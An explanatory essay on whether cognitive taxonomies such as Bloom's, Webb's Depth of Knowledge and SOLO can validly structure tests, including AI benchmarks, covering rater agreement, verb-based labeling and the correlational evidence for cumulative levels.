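# Cognitive taxonomies and the validity of AI capability evaluations

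## What is a cognitive taxonomy, and what must be true for it to structure a test?

A cognitive taxonomy sorts learning goals or test questions by the kind of thinking they call for, usually in levels that run from recalling a fact to judging or creating something. The best known is Bloom's taxonomy, which a group of American college examiners published in 1956. Teachers use these taxonomies to plan lessons, and test makers use them to decide what mix of questions, or items, an exam should have. Many builders of AI benchmarks have since adopted the levels, and some use them to draw conclusions about what a model can and cannot do. Those conclusions depend on claims about the levels that go well beyond their labels.

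### The original taxonomy

Bloom's taxonomy began as a way to save work. Krathwohl, who helped write both the 1956 scheme and its 2001 successor, recounts its origins in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*. He says Benjamin Bloom, then Associate Director of the Board of Examinations at the University of Chicago, wanted to reduce the yearly labor of preparing comprehensive examinations. Universities could swap items to build shared banks of items that measured the same educational objective. The idea took shape at an informal meeting of college examiners during the American Psychological Association's 1948 convention in Boston, and more than thirty people joined the conferences that followed.

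Swapping items takes a common vocabulary, and the examiners did not have one. Some teachers wanted students to "really understand" and others wanted them to "internalize knowledge", and nobody could tell whether they meant the same thing. Bloom, Engelhart and colleagues (1956), in *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives*, therefore named communication as their major purpose. They collected a large list of objectives from their own institutions and from the literature, separated the behavior in each objective from its subject matter, and arranged the behaviors from simplest to most complex. This produced six levels. Tariffs can serve as a single subject for all of them, with made-up items for illustration:

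| Level | What the test-taker does | An item about tariffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Remembers an idea or fact in roughly the form in which it was first met | What is a tariff? |
| Comprehension | Grasps a message well enough to restate it, summarize it or extend it | Put this in your own words: "Tariffs shelter producers at the expense of consumers." |
| Application | Uses a general idea or method in a particular situation | A country puts a 20% tariff on imported bicycles. What will probably happen to the price of bicycles made at home? |
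| Analysis | Breaks material into parts and makes the relations between them clear | An editorial argues that a steel tariff will save jobs. What does the argument take for granted? |
| Synthesis | Puts parts together into a pattern that was not there before | Draft a trade policy that shelters a new industry for ten years and limits the cost to households. |
| Evaluation | Judges the value of something against criteria | Which of these two tariff proposals is better for a poor farming country, and by what standard? |

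The levels in the table overlap, because an item at a complex level usually involves the simpler ones too. Bloom and colleagues therefore placed each objective in the most complex level that fits it. A more serious problem is that an item's level depends on who is answering. In their example, two students solve the same algebra problem. One saw the identical problem in class and remembers the solution, while the other has never seen it and has to reason from general principles. The item tests recall for the first student and a higher level for the second. They concluded that a judge can classify an item satisfactorily only by knowing, or assuming, what the test-takers have already learned.

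The taxonomy's own worked examples depend on assumptions about what the student has already seen. In one, students must pick out the statements that explain why sunburn is most severe in the middle of the day. This is classified as Application because the problem is assumed to be new to the student. Otherwise it could be a Knowledge item. Classifying an item for an AI model likewise depends on what its training data contained, which a benchmark builder often cannot determine.

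Bloom and colleagues also distinguished classifications from taxonomies, a difference that later users have mostly forgotten. A classification is a set of labels, like "fiction" and "nonfiction" in a library. The labels imply no order and may be fairly arbitrary, and they are good if people find them useful and can communicate with them. In a strict taxonomy, the order of the terms must match a real order in the things they describe, and only research can show that it does.

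They wanted the stricter structure, a cumulative hierarchy in which each level uses the abilities of all the levels below it and adds something new. They thought simple behaviors combine into complex ones, so that one level consists of behavior A, the next of A and B, and the next of A, B and C. They had looked for a psychological theory that would justify the order but had not found one that covered the range of objectives. They relied instead on their own reasoning and some results from their examinations, and described that evidence as "not entirely satisfactory".

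The book became better known than these cautions, and has sold more than a million copies, according to Kretchmar's (2021) overview, also titled *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives*. One of its most frequent uses, according to Krathwohl, has been the modest one of sorting test items or course goals by level to see how widely they spread. People who do this almost always find a heavy emphasis on recall.

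### The revised taxonomy

The 2001 revision renamed the levels, swapped the top two and changed the basic shape of the scheme. It started from the grammar of a learning objective. "Remember the law of supply and demand" has a verb, for what the student does, and a noun phrase, for what the student does it to. The original taxonomy's Knowledge level mixed the two by covering both the act of remembering and the kinds of thing a student might remember, and the revision separated them.

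The verbs became the six levels of the revised taxonomy: Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. Remember and Understand replaced Knowledge and Comprehension. Synthesis became Create and moved above Evaluate. Larsen, Endo and Yee (2022), in *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's Taxonomy*, trace this swap to evidence that the original had the two in the wrong order of complexity. The nouns became a separate dimension with four types of knowledge. Factual knowledge covers terms and details, conceptual knowledge covers principles and theories, procedural knowledge covers how to do something, and metacognitive knowledge covers thinking, including one's own.

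Crossing the six levels with the four types of knowledge gives a grid of 24 cells. Krathwohl fills it in for a school unit on colonial American history. Remembering the parts of the Parliamentary Acts goes under Remember, in the factual row. Writing an editorial as a colonist goes under Create, in both the factual and conceptual rows. The procedural and metacognitive rows stay empty, so he asks whether the teacher might have taught a procedure for editing. He uses the grid to notice gaps, and this works whether or not the levels form a hierarchy.

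In practice the two dimensions are less separate than the grid suggests. Larsen and colleagues classified 940 biology items, mostly from university courses, and found that the type of knowledge and the level tended to go together. They found no clear relationship between a question's wording and its level; an item containing the word "judge", for example, does not necessarily call for evaluation. Yet people often assign levels by verb, and the revision may have encouraged this by turning the levels into verbs.

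The revisers also loosened the hierarchy by letting neighboring levels overlap. Explaining something, which counts as Understand, may be more complex than carrying out a routine procedure, which counts as Apply. Krathwohl still defends a weaker form of the order, in which the center points of the six levels would probably run from simple to complex on a scale of judged complexity. That order describes how complex the typical item looks to a judge, so it does not imply that someone who succeeds at Analyze has the abilities that Apply requires. He expected the evidence for the new order to be about as good as for the old one, but Kretchmar reports a 1994 review that found the original hierarchy neither validated nor disproved.

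### Other schemes

Bloom's levels have competitors, some of which are also used in AI evaluation. Norman Webb's Depth of Knowledge, from 1997, came from work on whether school tests match the standards they are supposed to measure. It rates the cognitive demand of a task on four levels: recall and reproduction, skills and concepts, strategic thinking, and extended thinking.

The SOLO taxonomy (Structure of Observed Learning Outcomes), which John Biggs and Kevin Collis published in 1982, started from students' answers instead of objectives. It distinguishes answers that use one idea, list several separate ideas, relate the ideas to each other, or extend them to cases beyond the one given. Auckland UniServices' *Cognitive Processes in asTTle* (2004) describes how a New Zealand school testing system applied these levels to test items, calling the lower two "surface" and the upper two "deep".

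TIMSS, a large international study of mathematics and science achievement, uses just three cognitive domains. In its *Mathematics Cognitive Domains*, knowing covers facts, concepts and procedures; applying covers mostly familiar and routine problems; and reasoning covers unfamiliar situations, complex contexts and multi-step problems.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Whether any of these schemes "works" depends on what people use it for. A construct is the ability or trait that a score is supposed to reflect, such as reading comprehension, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score that way. The main American testing standards define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for the proposed uses of those scores, a definition Shepard (2016) calls the consensus view. On this view, it makes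 little sense to call a test valid without saying which interpretation and use are meant. A vocabulary test may be excellent evidence of how many words a child knows but poor evidence of how the child will do at university.

Suppose a test-taker gets 60% of the Analyze items right and 85% of the Remember items. One person might report these scores only as a fact about two groups of items. Another might conclude that the test-taker is weaker at analysis than at recall. A third might conclude that the test-taker has moved past the Remember level and is partway to the Analyze level. Each of these interpretations needs different evidence to support it, even though the scores are the same.

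### Four claims about the levels

Four different claims can stand behind such conclusions:

1. *Consistent assignment.* Judges who rate the same item independently usually give it the same level.
2. *Cumulative levels.* Each level draws on the abilities of all the levels below it and adds something.
3. *Rising difficulty.* Test-takers get higher-level items wrong more often.
4. *Different abilities.* Items at different levels measure different things, so that the people who are strong at one level are not simply the people who are strong at another.

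Explaining the claim about different abilities requires correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. If a hundred students take a recall test and an analysis test, the correlation is close to 1 when students who are ahead on one are ahead on the other by a proportionate amount. It is close to 0 when a student's recall score doesn't help predict their analysis score. The correlation doesn't depend on the average scores, so it is still 1 if every student scores exactly 30 points lower on analysis than on recall.

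Nobody observes an ability directly. Researchers infer it from correlations: when the same people keep doing well on two sets of items, one natural explanation is that a single underlying ability drives both. Scores also contain noise, such as lucky guesses and bad mornings, and noise drags the observed correlation down. Researchers can correct for this if they know the reliability of each test, meaning the share of the variation in its scores that is not noise:

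latent correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

With an observed correlation of 0.63 and reliabilities of 0.7 for both tests, the latent correlation is 0.63 ÷ 0.7, or 0.9. After this correction for measurement error, two tests that looked moderately related order people in nearly the same way. A latent correlation near 1 is evidence against treating the tests as measures of two abilities.

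How far the levels separate may also depend on who takes the test. Bloom and colleagues noted that scores for different objectives correlated very highly under one curriculum, but at a level not far from chance under another. If they were right, the separation depends partly on how people learned the material, and a finding about one group of learners may not apply to another.

The two claims most easily confused are that levels are cumulative and that difficulty rises with level. Bloom and colleagues inferred the second from the first, arguing that if the hierarchy is real, items that require only A should get more correct answers than items that require A and B. This follows only when both items require the same A. Say 90% of students know what a tariff is, and 80% of those can work out what happens to bicycle prices. Then 72% answer the Application item correctly, fewer than the 90% who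 answer the Knowledge item correctly. But perhaps only 20% remember the year of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act, which makes this pure recall item far harder than the bicycle question, even though the hierarchy in this example is intact.

A more difficult item also isn't necessarily a higher-level one. Auckland UniServices points out that bigger numbers or more steps may make a mathematics item more difficult without requiring deeper thinking. So a finding that higher-level items are harder is weak evidence that the levels are cumulative. Bloom and colleagues also offered as evidence that high scores on simple items with low scores on complex ones were more common than the reverse. This is weak evidence too, because any easy test paired with any hard test would tend to produce that pattern.

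### Which use needs which claim

The least demanding use of the levels is as a checklist of coverage. TIMSS aims to spend 35% of testing time on knowing, 40% on applying and 25% on reasoning in its eighth-grade mathematics test. Auckland UniServices required every 40-minute paper test that its system generated to have at least 25% surface items and at least 25% deep items. This use requires little more than that judges agree on the level of each item. Even if the levels all measured a single ability and had no particular order of difficulty, the checklist would still prevent a test writer from filling an exam with definitions.

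A taxonomy must meet a stricter condition to support a profile of strengths. The New Zealand system reports surface and deep scores separately and compares each with norms for similar pupils. If a class does clearly worse on deep items than on surface ones, Auckland UniServices suggests that the teacher help pupils relate and extend what they know, because teaching more facts may help less. That advice makes sense only if the two kinds of item measure abilities that can differ in strength within the same class. The norms matter because a raw gap between the scores might mean only that the deep items are harder for everybody.

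The most ambitious use of a taxonomy is as a ladder of ability. People using it this way describe a test-taker as having reached a level, and infer from success there that the test-taker has mastered the lower levels, or from failure at a low level that any success higher up must be a fluke. This requires items to be assigned to levels consistently and the levels to measure different abilities, and the levels must also be cumulative. Auckland UniServices discusses a pupil who scored higher on deep items than on surface ones, and suggests that such a pupil is careless with easy tasks or lacks some key knowledge. This result is ordinary in a profile, and useful to the teacher, but it should almost never happen on a strict ladder, because the missing knowledge should have blocked the deeper items too.

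A hierarchy can rest on difficulty alone, with one underlying ability and items that get steadily harder. But then its levels are not kinds of thinking, and the share of people who fail an item is a better guide to its place in the hierarchy than its assigned level. Test makers who pick a higher level simply to get harder items also rely on difficulty rising with level.

| Use of the levels | Typical conclusion | Claims it needs |
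| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage checklist | "A quarter of this test is reasoning items." | Consistent assignment |
| Way to set difficulty | "Analyze items will make this test harder." | Consistent assignment, rising difficulty |
| Profile of strengths | "This class is weaker at analysis than at recall." | Consistent assignment, different abilities |
| Ladder of ability | "This student has mastered everything up to Apply." | Consistent assignment, different abilities, cumulative levels |

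Consistent assignment appears in every row. If one competent judge labels the bicycle question Comprehension and another labels it Analysis, the taxonomy is unreliable even as a checklist, and any finding about what "Analyze items" measure depends on whose labels the researcher used.

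## Can judges agree on the level of a task?

Dempster and Kirby (2018) point out in *Inter-rater agreement in assigning cognitive demand to Life Sciences examination questions* that Bloom and colleagues reported high agreement when they sorted learning outcomes into levels, but reached it by discussing the cases. A group that argues until everyone accepts a label will agree under almost any scheme. Other people can rely on the levels only if judges who work separately tend to give the same item the same level.

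### Unanimity and panel size

According to Dempster and Kirby, Wood reported in 1977 that teachers who used Bloom's taxonomy to classify examination questions found it difficult to agree on the higher-order levels. How serious such disagreement looks depends partly on how it is measured. One simple measure is perfect agreement, the share of items that every judge puts at the same level.

The rate of perfect agreement falls as a panel grows. Suppose every item has a usual level, and each judge picks it 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two judges will both pick it for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items, five judges will all pick it for 33%, and 20 judges for about 1%. We can therefore infer very little from a low rate of perfect agreement in a large panel alone. Even if pairs of judges agreed on 75% of items, a panel of 20 would be unanimous on only about 6%.

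### Correcting for luck

Simple percentages can also flatter judges, because two people will sometimes agree by luck. Say two judges sort 100 items into lower-order (Remember and Understand) and higher-order (everything above), with these made-up results:

| | Judge B: lower | Judge B: higher | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A: lower | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Judge A: higher | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

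They agree on 80 items. But each of them calls 70% of items lower-order, so even if their labels had nothing to do with each other, they would both say "lower" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items and both say "higher" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. That makes 58% agreement by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judges covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

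A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all the items belong to one level. If each judge calls 88 of the 100 items lower-order and they still agree on 80, chance agreement is 79% and kappa drops to 0.05. Lopsided sets are common. Larsen and colleagues classified 81% of their 940 biology items as Remember or Understand, even after adding questions from standardized exams to balance the set.

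*On the reliability of applying educational taxonomies* (Coleman, 2017) gives two popular scales for interpreting kappa. On one, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, while on the other, 0.40 to 0.75 is fair to good. These ranges are conventions, and researchers can't use them to determine whether the labels are good enough for a particular purpose. Some studies instead use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and works with any number of judges. The usual minimum for alpha is 0.667.

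### Trained coders

Coleman found 21 studies that considered the reliability of educational taxonomies, and most reported moderate to high agreement. She adds that many don't say how they calculated agreement, and that studies with poor results are less likely to get published. The results also vary a lot with who did the judging, so the average isn't very informative.

The best results come from small teams that build a rubric together. In Larsen and colleagues' study, three coders independently classified items in batches of about 50. After each batch, they discussed every item and sharpened their definitions. On the 159 items that all three coded, kappa before discussion was 0.70 for the level and 0.68 for the type of knowledge. *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam* (Testa, Toscano and Rosato, 2018) reports a similar kappa of 0.67 for two of its authors,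 who sorted 174 statistics items into Knowledge, Comprehension and Application.

Practice seems to help judges agree. *The process of developing a rubric to assess the cognitive complexity* (2020) describes three academics who rated multiple-choice questions written by medical students, using a three-level rubric that they revised after each round. Their intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the questions and not from the raters, rose from 0.63 to 0.94 over rounds of 10, 15 and 100 questions. The first figure is uncertain because it rests on only 10 questions. In mathematics, *Reliable application of the MATH taxonomy sheds light on assessment practices* reports that a calibration process helped four novices reach high agreement when classifying questions by the skills they require.

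But a team can agree well because its members have settled on their own rules. Larsen and colleagues repeatedly disagreed about Understand and Analyze, whose official descriptions are nearly synonymous in places. They borrowed an idea from the SOLO taxonomy and classified an item as Understand if it calls for one relationship between ideas, and as Analyze if it calls for several relationships fitted into a larger whole. This rule is sensible, but another team could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. Both teams might then have a kappa of 0.70 internally and a much lower one with each other.

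The three creators of the Blooming Biology Tool, a rubric for biology questions, rated 500 questions, and at least two of them agreed on 91% of the questions. Three people choosing at random among six levels would do so on 44%. The same three people also rated 585 exam questions for another study, with a kappa of 0.53. Dempster and Kirby object that nobody had yet shown the tool to be reliable when other people use it.

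Dempster and Kirby's own study is the best evidence that training can fail to make judges agree. Four evaluators, including a university academic and two experienced teachers, wrote descriptors for four levels and applied them to South African school-leaving exams in the life sciences. They first discussed every question in three past papers until they reached consensus, then rated further papers separately. Agreement was still only poor to fair. The evaluators found the work difficult and kept going back to the descriptors. Dempster and Kirby conclude that such ratings are not a reliable way to judge the standard of an exam.

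### Teachers on their own

Ordinary teachers do worse. Karpen and Welch (2016), in *Assessing the Inter-Rater Reliability and Accuracy of Pharmacy Faculty's Bloom's Taxonomy Classifications*, gave pharmacy faculty six sample exam questions, each written to illustrate a particular level, which should have made them among the easiest to classify. Reliability among the 21 participants was 0.25, and they picked the intended level only 46% of the time.

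Accuracy rose to 81.8% when Karpen and Welch merged the six levels into three: Knowledge, Comprehension with Application, and everything above. Some of this gain is automatic, since with one question per level, random guesses among the six levels would be right 17% of the time on the full scheme and 39% on the merged one. Karpen and Welch also chose the grouping after seeing which mistakes people had made, which favors it. *A Mulitdisciplinary Assessment of Faculty Accuracy and Reliability with Bloom's Taxonomy*, a follow-up with 30 questions and faculty from many disciplines, again found that this grouping improved accuracy. But agreement between raters remained low, and faculty with more experience did no better.

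Judges can disagree even when there are only two levels. Monrad, Bibler Zaidi and colleagues (2021), in *What faculty write versus what students see*, asked medical faculty, students and education assessment experts to sort 90 multiple-choice questions into lower-order (recall) and higher-order (application and analysis). Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 among both the faculty and the students, but 0.90 among the assessment experts, so consistent sorting was possible. The faculty then wrote 25 new questions, each intended to be lower-order or higher-order, and ten students classified them. The students agreed with the writers 63% of the time, when about 50% would be expected by chance, and the average kappa was 0.256.

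None of the studies in Coleman's review directly tested the effect of training, and one of them suggests that a lack of training only partly explains why teachers disagree. Näsström (2009) had four assessment experts and four teachers classify 35 Swedish mathematics objectives on two occasions, after both groups had discussed the taxonomy and seen examples. Kappa on the two occasions was 0.47 and 0.41 for the experts, and 0.15 and 0.24 for the teachers. When the teachers repeated the exercise months later, they gave an objective the same classification as before only 25% of the time, compared with 51% for the experts.

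Knowing the subject may not help judges agree much either. Coleman describes a study by van Hoeij and colleagues (2004) of 179 short essay questions from a veterinary course. In one module, five subject experts agreed perfectly on 16% of the questions, while three people from outside the subject agreed perfectly on 42%. Most of that difference could be due to panel size, since five people are less likely than three to all agree. But the kappas for pairs of judges, which avoid this problem, were below 0.4 in both groups.

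### Depth of Knowledge and SOLO

Webb's Depth of Knowledge has been used widely in practice because American states rely on it in alignment studies, which check whether a test matches the official standards. *Examining the Impact of a Consensus Approach to Content Alignment Studies* (Russell and Moncaleano, 2020) studied panels of seven to nine trained teachers as they rated the items on twelve Massachusetts tests. The state had reduced the scheme to three levels: identify or recall, infer or analyze, and evaluate or apply. This puts application in the top level, whereas Bloom put it below analysis. Before any discussion, fewer than 70% of the panel agreed on the level for 110 of the 372 items (30%). We would expect roughly this result if each teacher picked an item's usual level 75% of the time.

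Judges can disagree even about quite simple items. In a Florida Department of Education alignment study of fifth-grade mathematics, six reviewers were not unanimous on any of the first five items, and they split three to three on two of them. All the disagreements were between Level 1 and Level 2, roughly the difference between recalling a procedure and having to think about which one to use.

Whether disagreement between judges matters depends on what the state does with the ratings. After the Massachusetts panels discussed the disputed items, agreement rose on all 12 tests, but the overall verdicts on alignment barely changed for 11 of them. Errors on individual items can cancel out when the ratings are used to count a test's items at each level. However, Webb, Herman and Webb (2006), in *Alignment of Mathematics State-level Standards and Assessments*, found substantial disagreement among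 reviewers, including over which objective an item matched, and alignment looked weaker when they took this into account.

There are few figures for SOLO, and they are not very comparable. Coleman cites two small studies by Chan and colleagues (2002) in which pairs of trained raters classified students' written work. The raters' SOLO levels correlated at 0.60 in one and 0.66 in the other, while their Bloom levels correlated at 0.93 and 0.68. In another study, a researcher's and a teacher's SOLO levels correlated at 0.49. These correlations would stay high even if one rater always rated one level higher than the other. The raters were also applying SOLO to students' answers, so they didn't have to guess how a student would approach a question, and it's a little surprising that they didn't agree more closely.

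### The level depends on who is answering

Judges disagree in large part because they have to guess how a student will approach a question. Bloom and colleagues already knew that an item can test recall for one student and reasoning for another. Larsen and colleagues give a modern example in which a question about a graph changes from Analyze to Remember if the instructor hands out a study guide listing the accepted analyses of that graph. Two judges who know different classes could therefore correctly assign the same item to different levels. Larsen and colleagues couldn't know what had happened in each class, so they coded only what was in the item itself.

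Stringer, Santen and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Bloom's Taxonomy in Multiple Choice Questions*, tested whether students and experts agree on the level of a question. They gave 137 first-year medical students a practice exam on hormones and glands. A panel of clinicians and educators had agreed that ten items were lower-order (Remember and Understand) and ten were higher-order. After answering each item, students judged which kind it was. On average, they matched the panel 70% of the time.

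Students who got an item wrong were more likely to call it higher-order, whichever level the panel had intended. On higher-order items, their odds of doing so were 3.8 times those of students who answered correctly, and on lower-order items they were about 2.6 times as high. The extreme case was Question 8, which the panel had labeled higher-order. 98.5% of the students got it right, and 81% called it lower-order. Stringer and colleagues think the students recognized a familiar pattern and didn't need to analyze anything.

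That is plausible, but the study doesn't show it directly, because nobody observed how the students reached their answers. A student who struggles with an obscure fact may call the item higher-order just because it felt hard. So the pattern may come partly from real differences in how students think and partly from students confusing level with difficulty.

One remedy is to specify the test-taker. Central Rivers AEA, an education agency in Iowa, tells raters in its Depth of Knowledge guidance to consider the prior knowledge students in the grade would normally have. This gives judges a common target, but they still have to agree on what a typical student knows. Dempster and Kirby describe an essay question that asks students to weigh several sources and argue whether South Africa's natural environment will survive population growth. As described, the task calls for analysis, evaluation and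 synthesis, but South African students are coached to write this kind of essay, and a judge who didn't know that would probably misjudge what the task requires of them.

### Verbs are poor guides

Judges can't observe a student's thinking, so they often classify a task by its verb. Universities encourage this by publishing lists of verbs for each level. Stanny (2016), in *Reevaluating Bloom's Taxonomy*, compared 30 of these lists and found no verb that appeared under the same level in all of them. Of the 433 different verbs, 45.5% appeared under two or more levels, and "choose", "relate" and "select" appeared under all six. The other 54.5% appeared under only one level, but that figure overstates agreement, since a verb that only one list includes will usually have only one level. Much of the confusion arises because a verb's level depends on its context. For example, recognizing the definition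 of a term is recall, whereas recognizing a professional situation that creates a conflict of interest takes judgment.

Larsen and colleagues tested the same idea on real exam questions. Their set had 834 items from 12 biology courses at one American university, plus 106 sample items from the Advanced Placement biology exam and the medical school admission test. They could identify a distinct prompt word in 771 items. More than half of the items had no action verb at all and used a word like "which" or "what". These were the five most common prompt words, with the number of items at each level:

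| Prompt word | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze | Evaluate | Create |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which | 85 | 91 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| What | 55 | 62 | 25 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Describe | 30 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| How | 9 | 30 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Explain | 6 | 27 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

They summarized this with an index of evenness from ecology, where it measures how evenly a habitat's animals are spread across species. Here, the index is close to 0 when nearly all uses of a word fall at one level and equals 1 when they are spread evenly across levels. The five words score between 0.58 and 0.85.

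However, the index counts only the levels at which a word occurs, so "name", with 13 Remember items and 14 Understand items, gets a perfect 1.00 even though it never occurs at the other four levels. A more direct measure is how much knowing the word improves a guess at the item's level. Labeling every item in the table Understand would be right 46% of the time, and guessing each prompt word's most common level would be right 48% of the time. For the five most common action verbs, the improvement is from 53% to 60%. Verbs carry some information about level ("explain" usually means Understand), but not nearly enough to label an item.

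Larsen and colleagues also measured how strongly an item's type of knowledge was associated with its level. Factual items made up 38% of the set and Remember items 44%, so about 17% of all items would be in both groups if the two dimensions were independent, but 28% were. In a statistical test, the probability of an association this strong arising by chance was less than 1 in 10,000. The items fell into three clusters: factual knowledge with Remember, procedural knowledge with Apply, and conceptual knowledge with all the other levels. None of the items tested metacognitive knowledge.

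The cause could be biology itself or the habits of the people who write biology exams, and we can't tell which from the data. Either way, the pattern complicates any comparison between levels. If students do worse on Analyze items than on Remember items, it may be because they find concepts harder than facts, not because analyzing is harder than remembering.

Larsen and colleagues recommend classifying items on both dimensions, because some items fall outside the usual pairings and judges could otherwise misclassify them. They also suggest recording every process an item involves, since an item about experimental data may require both analysis and a good deal of remembered vocabulary. Judges usually give each item only one label, which forces them to choose between labels that are both partly right.

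### What mislabeling does to a score gap

Suppose that every item does have one correct level for the people taking the test. A test has 100 lower-order and 100 higher-order items, and students get 80% of the lower-order items right and 60% of the higher-order ones, a gap of 20 points. Now suppose a judge mislabels 25% of the items in each tier at random. The items labeled lower-order will be 75 that really are and 25 that belong in the other tier, and the same happens in reverse:

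- Score on items labeled lower-order: 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75%
- Score on items labeled higher-order: 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 80 = 65%

The gap is now 10 points, half its true size, although the students' answers haven't changed. In general, with two equal tiers and a share *m* of each mislabeled at random, the observed gap is the true gap × (1 − 2*m*). And if two judges make such errors independently, the kappa between them will be (1 − 2*m*)². This makes it possible to translate agreement into damage:

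| Share of items each judge mislabels | Kappa between two such judges | How a true 20-point gap appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.81 | 18 points |
| 10% | 0.64 | 16 points |
| 20% | 0.36 | 12 points |
| 25% | 0.25 | 10 points |

The medical faculty in the study by Monrad and colleagues had an alpha of 0.37, which is close to the 20% row. Larsen's coders had a kappa of 0.70, which would preserve about 17 of the 20 points if it came from a two-way split. Using several judges also helps. If three judges each mislabel 25% of items independently and the majority decides, 16% of the final labels are wrong and the gap recovers to about 14 points.

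Mislabeling distorts results more when the tiers are uneven in size. If only 20 of 100 items are truly higher-order and a judge mislabels 25% of each tier, the items labeled higher-order will include 20 lower-order items and only 15 higher-order ones. The 20-point gap between the tiers then shrinks to 7 points.

All of this assumes that labeling errors are random, in which case they can only make a difference between the tiers look smaller. Errors that depend on an item's difficulty can also create a false difference. If a test's two tiers are equally hard, with easy and hard items in each, a judge who tends to call the hard items higher-order will still produce a gap between them. The medical students did something similar when they tended to call the items they had missed higher-order. A high kappa doesn't rule this out, because judges with the same tendency will agree with each other.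 So will two runs of the same language model, when a benchmark builder uses one to assign the labels.

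## Does each level build on the ones below it?

Bloom and colleagues proposed a hierarchy in which each level adds something to the one below it, so the levels can be written as A, AB and ABC. Educators often repeat a stronger version, in which nobody can master one category without mastering the category before it. *Creating an Empirically Derived Bloom's Wheel* (Bender and Gibbons, 2025) describes the original taxonomy this way, although it also lists findings that don't fit.

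A task at one level can require knowledge from a lower level. For example, a student has to know what a tariff is to work out how a tariff on bicycles affects prices. A stronger claim is that people must master one level before attempting the next. It doesn't follow from the example that the student must master recall in economics before attempting any application, and it's unclear what mastering recall would mean. Most of the research conflates the two claims.

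Nobody can directly observe which abilities a person uses to answer an item. Showing that higher-level items are harder isn't enough to show that each level builds on the ones below it, because a harder item needn't draw on more abilities. *Low-Stakes, Growth-Oriented Testing in Large-Enrollment General Chemistry 1* still presents item difficulties under the heading "Taxonomy Is Hierarchical". Most researchers have instead looked for the correlations between scores that a hierarchy would produce. A few have checked which levels individual people master, or have trained people at one level and tested them at another.

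### The correlations a hierarchy should produce

Suppose every student takes a separate test for each of three levels. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the scores contain no noise, that the ingredients add up, and that students who are good at one ingredient are no more likely than others to be good at the next. Then:

- Level 1 score = A
- Level 2 score = A + B
- Level 3 score = A + B + C

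Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the variances of the three ingredients, which measure how widely students differ on each. The definition of correlation then gives:

- Correlation of levels 1 and 2 = √(*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*))
- Correlation of levels 2 and 3 = √((*a* + *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*))
- Correlation of levels 1 and 3 = √(*a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*))

If we multiply the first two, *a* + *b* cancels and the result is the third. So if levels 1 and 2 correlate at 0.76 and levels 2 and 3 at 0.80, levels 1 and 3 should correlate at 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.61. Add a fourth level that correlates with the third at 0.75, and the same rule fills in the whole table:

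| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Level 2 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Level 3 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Level 4 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |

This pattern is a simplex. The correlations are highest next to the diagonal and shrink toward the corners.

A simplex has no direct links between levels that aren't neighbors. The level 3 score is just the level 2 score plus C, so among students with the same level 2 score, those who did better at level 1 should do no better at level 3. Researchers can check this with a regression, which estimates how much the level 1 score still helps to predict the level 3 score once the level 2 score is known:

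direct link = (r13 − r12 × r23) ÷ (1 − r12²)

Here r13 is the correlation between levels 1 and 3, and so on. If r13 were 0.70 instead of 0.61, the direct link between those levels would be (0.70 − 0.608) ÷ (1 − 0.578) = 0.22. Bloom's six levels make 15 pairs, of which five are neighbors. Any of the other ten could have a direct link, which a strict hierarchy rules out.

A set of tests can pass this check without any hierarchy. If all the tests measured a single ability without noise, every correlation would be 1. The product rule would then hold exactly, since 1 × 1 = 1, even though no level added anything to the one below. The check also can't show which end of the taxonomy is the base. Swapping levels 1 and 3 leaves the rule unchanged, so the correlations fit an upside-down taxonomy, with Evaluation at the bottom, equally well.

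A true hierarchy can also fail the check. Suppose the correlations of 0.76, 0.80 and 0.61 are correct for the underlying abilities, but each test has a reliability of 0.7. Noise then lowers the observed correlations to 0.53, 0.56 and 0.43. The product of the first two is 0.30, well below 0.43, and the formula gives a direct link of 0.18 that doesn't exist. This happens because the level 2 test doesn't fully capture a student's level 2 ability, so the level 1 score still adds some information about that ability.

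### Kropp and Stoker's tests

Ten years after the taxonomy appeared, Kropp and Stoker (1966) made an early and very large attempt to check whether each level builds on the ones below it. For *The Construction and Validation of Tests of the Cognitive Processes*, they wrote four tests of 95 items each and gave them to students in grades 9 to 12. Between 1,100 and 1,500 students in each grade took each test. The 16 combinations of test and grade let them check whether an order of levels found in one appeared in the others. The groups were also large enough that sampling error was a minor concern. With 1,100 students, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.02.

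The first four levels, from Knowledge to Analysis, came out roughly in Bloom's order, but Synthesis and Evaluation were out of place.

This is probably the best evidence that the lower part of the taxonomy has some real order. It comes from four separate tests and from students of different ages, and it's hard to see why arbitrary labels would produce it. But levels that run roughly from simple to complex are much weaker evidence than an A, AB, ABC pattern, in which each level contains all of the one before it.

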